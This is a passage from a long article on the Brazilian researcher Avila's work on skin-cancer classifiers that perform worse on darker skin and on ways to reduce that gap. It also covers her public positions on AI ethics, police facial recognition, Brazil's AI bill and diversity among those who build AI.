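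The best evidence of a gap comes from a larger Brazilian study published in 2026, *Investigação e aprimoramento de sistemas de diagnóstico auxiliado por computador na identificação*, by Magesk, Bouzon and colleagues. They used PAD-UFES-20+, which extends the UFES collection to 17,578 smartphone and tablet images. Clinicians had assessed the patients' skin types in person. The team trained seven architectures to distinguish six diagnoses from the image and clinical information such as age and symptoms. Balanced accuracy was 70–72% for skin types I to III and 58–66% for types IV to VI, and the difference was statistically significant for six of the seven architectures. A change of camera or clinic is a much less likely explanation than in the earlier tests, because the training and test images came from the same collection. The scarcity of images of darker skin is a more likely explanation,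 since only 570 images, about 3%, showed types IV to VI, and 25 of those were melanomas.

But performance does not always fall with darker skin, and the gap measured for one disease is a poor guide to the gap for another. In *Improving dermatology classifiers across populations using images generated by large diffusion models* (2022), researchers trained a model on the lightest skin types and tested it on the others. For neutrophilic dermatoses, a group of inflammatory diseases, accuracy was 24.3% on the darkest types and 31.1% on the intermediate ones. For psoriasis the order reversed, with 75.3% on the darkest types and 49.5% on the intermediate ones.

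### Separate models, reweighting and new data

If classifiers do work less well on dark skin, one response is to build separate models for it. Barros and colleagues call it unacceptable that neglect of diverse datasets should make this necessary. They object mainly that it is unjust for black patients to need a special product because developers left them out of the ordinary one. There is also a practical reason to agree with them, since a separate model would have to learn from images of dark skin, which the field lacks.

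The case for specialised models is stronger when they specialise by body site. Nadelmann and colleagues explain that acral melanomas are often symmetrical and evenly coloured, so the usual warning signs, such as asymmetry and varied colour, are less useful. Dermatologists have a separate checklist for these lesions, BRAAFF, which gives most weight to pigment along the skin's ridges. In *The BRAAFF-Annotated Acral Lesions Dataset (BALD)* (2025), researchers combined the answers of 409 readers to score 666 dermoscopic images with this checklist. The combined scores correctly identified 92.4% of the melanomas and 89.1% of the moles. A model for acral lesions could use the same patterns and would serve patients of every skin colour.

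Reweighting keeps a single model but makes errors on rare groups count for more in training. It has the same aim as GroupDRO, described in the previous section. Magesk and colleagues weighted each combination of diagnosis and skin group by its rarity. Before they rescaled the weights, an error on a melanoma from the darker group counted about 13 times as much as an error on one from the lighter group.

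This narrowed the gap in all seven architectures, but partly because balanced accuracy fell by 2 to 7 points on lighter skin, the majority group. On darker skin it rose by 1 to 7 points in six architectures and fell by 3 in ResNet-50. The largest gain was from 58% to 65% according to the results table, although the abstract gives 69%. The differences between skin groups were no longer statistically significant, but they may not have disappeared, since some of the darker-skin scores varied widely between test splits.

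Magesk and colleagues acknowledge that the two-group division may also hide differences within each group. *Mitigating Individual Skin Tone Bias in Skin Lesion Classification through Distribution-Aware Reweighting* (2025) addresses this by basing the weights on a continuous measure of skin colour. This approach requires a reliable measurement for each image, but *LesionTABE* (Mexia Diaz, 2026) lists unreliable automatic skin-tone labels among the obstacles to work on bias.

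Neither method can supply examples that the training data lacks, and the new datasets fill only part of the gap. BALD has 144 acral melanomas, twice the number of ISIC images in Barros's test. But its patients were European or Asian, it does not record skin tone, and its creators note that it does not represent patients with very dark skin. *DermAI* (2026) describes a new set of images collected during routine consultations at a Brazilian public university hospital, with a wide range of skin tones. Models trained on public data did not perform well on these images, but the images also varied in device and surroundings, so skin tone may not be the main cause.

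Avila's group has continued its own work under the names Dark Skin Matters and Peles Negras Importam ("Black Skins Matter"). The project received a Google Award for Inclusion Research in 2022 and an award from L'Oréal Brasil in 2025.

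## Her public positions on AI and on who builds it

Carreira interviewed Avila in 2021 for *Quais os limites éticos da inteligência artificial e como evitar vieses discriminatórios?*, a year before Barros's first results on acral lesions. Skin cancer was already one of Avila's examples. The available pictures were "essentially of white people", she said, so nobody should expect a model trained on them to work as well in Brazil as in other countries. She compared AI to electricity, which people notice only when it is missing. She expected it to bring more personalised medicine and less waste in food production, but was concerned about the conditions under which people use models.

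### Conditions for using a model

Avila said of diagnosis that "you don't expect the machine to do it alone". She prefers the term "augmented intelligence", in which a person and a machine together give a better answer. Tschandl and colleagues found in 2020 that good AI support did make clinicians more accurate, but that faulty support misled even experts. Doctors need to know a model's weaknesses to correct for them.

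"I think our models should come out with a medicine leaflet", Avila said. The leaflet would list what each model is for and when not to use it. For the six networks in Barros's tests, developers might recommend dermoscopic images like those in the ISIC Archive and warn against using ordinary photographs of any skin colour. To write a leaflet, developers would have to decide whom the model is for and test it on varied cases, which Avila said they often failed to do.

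A medicine's leaflet is credible largely because a regulator has reviewed the trials behind it, and one that developers wrote without that review would be less so. A stricter version of this idea came up in 2025 at hearings on an AI bill in Brazil's Chamber of Deputies. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) lists a proposal to allow AI in health care only after formal proof that it works clinically, with continuous monitoring afterwards.

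Avila also said that people should withdraw a faulty system while they study it, rather than leave it running while it improves. "Study it, but not in the deployed model", she told Carreira. But withdrawal can also harm people, depending on what alternative they have. A skin-lesion classifier that fails on dark skin might still help a light-skinned patient who has no access to a dermatologist. A leaflet could restrict that tool to the patients for whom it works, but it couldn't restrict a street camera in the same way, because the camera scans everyone who passes.

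Carreira asked Avila whether the bias-detection tools that large technology companies use are effective. Avila said they are, "but always for a scope", meaning for particular data and a particular kind of program. Models can output numbers, images or video, and no single technique covers them all. Her group's later work on artifacts fits this answer, since GroupDRO protected only against the artifacts the team had labelled. When such a tool finds no bias, that result therefore rules out only the biases it was built to detect.

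### Ethics in technical courses

Avila said in the interview that in computing, mathematics, statistics and engineering courses, "we need to talk more about ethics and less about technique". She gave the example of an exercise from one of her own classes, in which one group of students had to define ethics and another had to find a news story about an ethical failure in AI. The students began to question the problems they were solving and the data they were using, and their final project differed from the one they had planned.

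This is a teacher's account of one class, with no comparison group. It suggests that a small task can change what students choose to build, but it doesn't suggest that their models were fairer. She also pointed out that large machine-learning conferences had begun asking authors similar questions about their data and testing.

Avila repeated the slogan in April 2023 in a conversation with the anthropologist Marisol Marini, which the anthropology podcast Mundaréu released as *Todo laboratório é sobre pessoas*. Marini objected to the contrast, saying that a technique without an ethical basis could not count as a good one. Marini also said she had tried and failed to raise such questions with bioengineers developing artificial hearts, who suggested that she ask patients what colour of device they would like.

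Marini's experience shows how easily engineers can treat ethics as somebody else's job. Avila's exercise partly avoids this because the students apply the questions to their own project. According to Avila's UNICAMP page, she and Marini jointly supervise Nina da Hora's research on how differences in face shape affect recognition algorithms across ethnic groups.

### Facial recognition

In the 2021 interview, facial recognition was the system Avila most clearly wanted withdrawn. "Facial recognition shouldn't be in use!" she said. She gave two reasons, which need different answers.

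Her first reason is that the software fails on black people. Developers who release it have to check whether it works for everyone, and she asked how many existing models did not work on black skin. She said that a black person whom the police arrest after a false match is a victim twice, of racism and of the system's mistake.

How much this matters depends on the error rate. If cameras compared a million faces a day with a list of people with arrest warrants, and the software wrongly matched one innocent person in 100,000, it would produce ten false alerts a day. If five people on the list walked past and the software recognised four of them, ten of the day's 14 alerts would be wrong. Software that made one false match in ten million would produce one false alert every ten days. Better accuracy can therefore answer this argument, if it holds for every group. In 2019 the US National Institute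 of Standards and Technology found that many algorithms produced far more false matches for African and East Asian faces than for white ones, but that some of the most accurate showed almost no difference.

Her second reason is that the technology harms people who are already disadvantaged and "only worsens a situation that already exists". Equal accuracy does not rule this out. If the false-match rate is the same for everyone but cameras scan the residents of one district ten times as often, each of them faces ten times the risk of a false alert. And if police and courts pursue black people more readily for the same conduct, even a system that makes no errors will help police carry out the resulting warrants more efficiently.

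As an example, Avila said that because Brazil's prisons hold more black people than white, an algorithm trained on prison data would learn to pick out black people for arrest. Her example describes a program that predicts who is a criminal, whereas police cameras usually compare a face with a list of known people. The bias she describes can still affect these systems through the choice of who is on the list and where the cameras are placed.

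The best argument for police use of facial recognition is that a camera network can find people a judge has ordered arrested, when no officer could memorise thousands of faces. São Paulo's city government credits its network, Smart Sampa, with more than a thousand such captures. Supporters can add that an officer checks each match before making an arrest, and that black Brazilians, who make up about three quarters of the country's homicide victims, would gain most from a fall in violence. On this view, unjust warrants are a reason to reform the courts, since nobody proposes that police stop serving warrants by other means.

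But a count of captures does not show whether violence fell or how many innocent people the police stopped. An officer may also check a match only after a frightening public stop. In April 2024, police in Aracaju, the capital of Sergipe, removed a young black man from a football stadium because of a false match, and the state then suspended police use of the system.

The best-known figures on facial recognition arrests are from 2019, when the Rede de Observatórios da Segurança, a network of Brazilian research groups, counted 151 in four states. It could establish race in only 42 cases, and 38 of those people (90%) were black. However, more than half of the arrests took place in Bahia, where about 80% of the population is black. The count does not show how many of the arrests were mistakes, or that the software singled out black people.

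The second argument is harder to prove, but it supports a lasting ban, whereas the first supports only a suspension until the software works equally well for everyone. Avila made both arguments, and in the interview she also described the wider debate about not using facial recognition to make decisions about anything. She does not object to all computer vision that could help the police. Several of her students work on classifying images of child sexual abuse, and two earlier theses on the subject won human rights awards from Unicamp and the Vladimir Herzog Institute.

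Politicians have often favoured facial recognition. Conexão Itajubá's *Proposições legislativas sobre IA favorecem controle e vigilância* describes a study of AI bills in Brazil's legislatures. The study found that right-wing parties dominated the agenda on technology and policing, and that they encouraged facial recognition in street policing when they chaired state public-security committees.

### The hearing on the AI bill

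The main attempt at a national law is PL 2338/23, which the Senate passed in December 2024. Brasil de Fato reported that the bill sets stricter rules for high-risk systems and bans public authorities from ranking people by their social behaviour to decide, illegitimately or disproportionately, who gets services. The Senate's text also prohibits real-time facial recognition in public places but makes exceptions for recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. Since those are the main uses of networks such as Smart Sampa, the bill would still allow much of what Avila opposes.

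The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies. As Congresso em Foco's *Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado* (2025) reported, the Chamber set up a special committee chaired by Luísa Canziani, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur to draft its version of the bill. Avila spoke on AI in public services and critical infrastructure at the last of the committee's 12 public hearings, on 30 September 2025.

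Her slides began with a definition. When a machine "learns", it becomes more precise at a specific task according to a specific metric "that a person defined". The next slide held a single word, "Who?" Avila (2025), in *Sistemas de IA, IA no serviço público e em infraestruturas críticas*, then put three pairs of questions to the deputies:

- With whose interests and goals is AI made? Which priorities become services, and which do people ignore?
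- Who makes it? Who does the work, and who is excluded?
- Whom is it for? Who benefits, and who is neglected or harmed?

The questions come almost directly from *Data Feminism*, the 2020 book in which Catherine D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein ask who does data science, for whom, and with whose interests and goals in mind. Avila replaced data science with AI and, for an audience of legislators, asked about priorities that become services rather than products. She was teaching a graduate course called Feminismo de Dados ("Data Feminism") that same semester. In the book, such questions belong to the first step, examining power, and the next principle is to challenge power where it is unjust. A law would need that second step too, because the questions identify who gains and who loses but not what the state should do about it.

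The definition on her first slide makes the questions more concrete. For example, her group's skin-lesion networks did well or badly depending on which metric and images the researchers chose.

Her questions also apply to the hearings themselves. Rodrigues and colleagues found that 33.1% of outside speakers across the hearings came from the private sector, 27.7% from government, 21.6% from civil society and 15% from the technical and scientific community. The shares they report for the session where Avila spoke correspond to three speakers from government, two from companies, two from universities and none from civil society. They note that some speakers belonged to more than one sector, so the categories are rough. They also say the Chamber's website has recordings and full transcripts of the sessions.

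Canziani also asked who is left out, but she focused on poor internet access. She said that 12 million Brazilian homes had no internet and that more than half the population had slow or poor connections, in remarks published the day after the hearing (Correio Braziliense, 2025). Wider access would bring the benefits of AI to more people without making a classifier work better for them.

On 9 June 2026, the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote and said that progress depended on first reaching an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The agreement matters because any changes the Chamber makes must go back to the Senate. Ribeiro was still drafting his report (Correio do Povo, 2026, *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*).

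### Who builds the models

Avila's question about who does the work draws on her own experience. She told Mundaréu that when she was applying for a permanent post at Unicamp, the panels were often all male. She stopped wearing red nail polish to the interviews and mentioning her outreach projects. In one competition in 2016, she described teaching programming logic to girls from public schools. Afterward, a panel member advised her not to talk about "these feminist things" because it looked bad.

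As a professor, she noticed that young men asked to join her research without wondering whether they were capable of it, while young women waited until they had a perfect CV and then listed what they did not know. She began to approach the women herself, and by 2023 her team had many more women than men.

Avila also told Carreira about Meninas SuperCientistas ("Girl Super-Scientists"), an initiative in which women researchers talk about their work to girls in the sixth to ninth years of school. She said that a girl who sees what the researchers do can conclude "I can do it too!" without anyone telling her that a subject is for women. She thinks it is useful for men to see this as well.

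Fairness to the girls is reason enough for such a programme, but Avila also argues, on practical grounds, that a diverse team will notice failures that others miss. Her example, which she called silly, was an Instagram filter that changes hair colour. It worked well on someone with straight hair but badly on her own curls. A developer with curly hair would probably have noticed the problem before release.

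Belonging to an affected group did not make the gap in her own field's data obvious to Avila from the start. Datasets had left out lesions on the hands, feet and nails, and her laboratory had studied melanoma for years before Barros tested its models on these acral lesions. Avila told Mundaréu that she cried when she realised "we were excluding ourselves". The discovery may have mattered more to her because she belonged to the affected group.

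Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2020) tested a related claim in *Biased Programmers? Or Biased Data?* They had about 400 AI engineers each build an algorithm to predict people's performance in mathematics, and randomly varied the engineers' training data, incentives and guidance on ethics. Most of the bias in the predictions came from biased training data. They found no evidence that women or engineers from minorities wrote less biased code.

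The experiment did find that engineers from the same demographic group tended to make similar errors, so averaging predictions across groups gave better results. This supports a modest version of Avila's claim, that a mixed group can do better because its members make different mistakes, even if no member is less biased than the others. But the engineers worked alone and the researchers combined their predictions afterwards, so the experiment did not test the kind of team Avila described, whose members question one another's work and try a model on themselves.

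If training data is the main source of bias, recruiting a more diverse team will not be enough without money to collect better data. In 2021 Avila told Carreira that investment in Brazilian science was "falling drastically" and that universities were suffering. Companies had begun paying universities to train people because they could not find enough programmers, let alone specialists. She was impressed by what researchers achieved with so little and wondered what they would do with proper funding.
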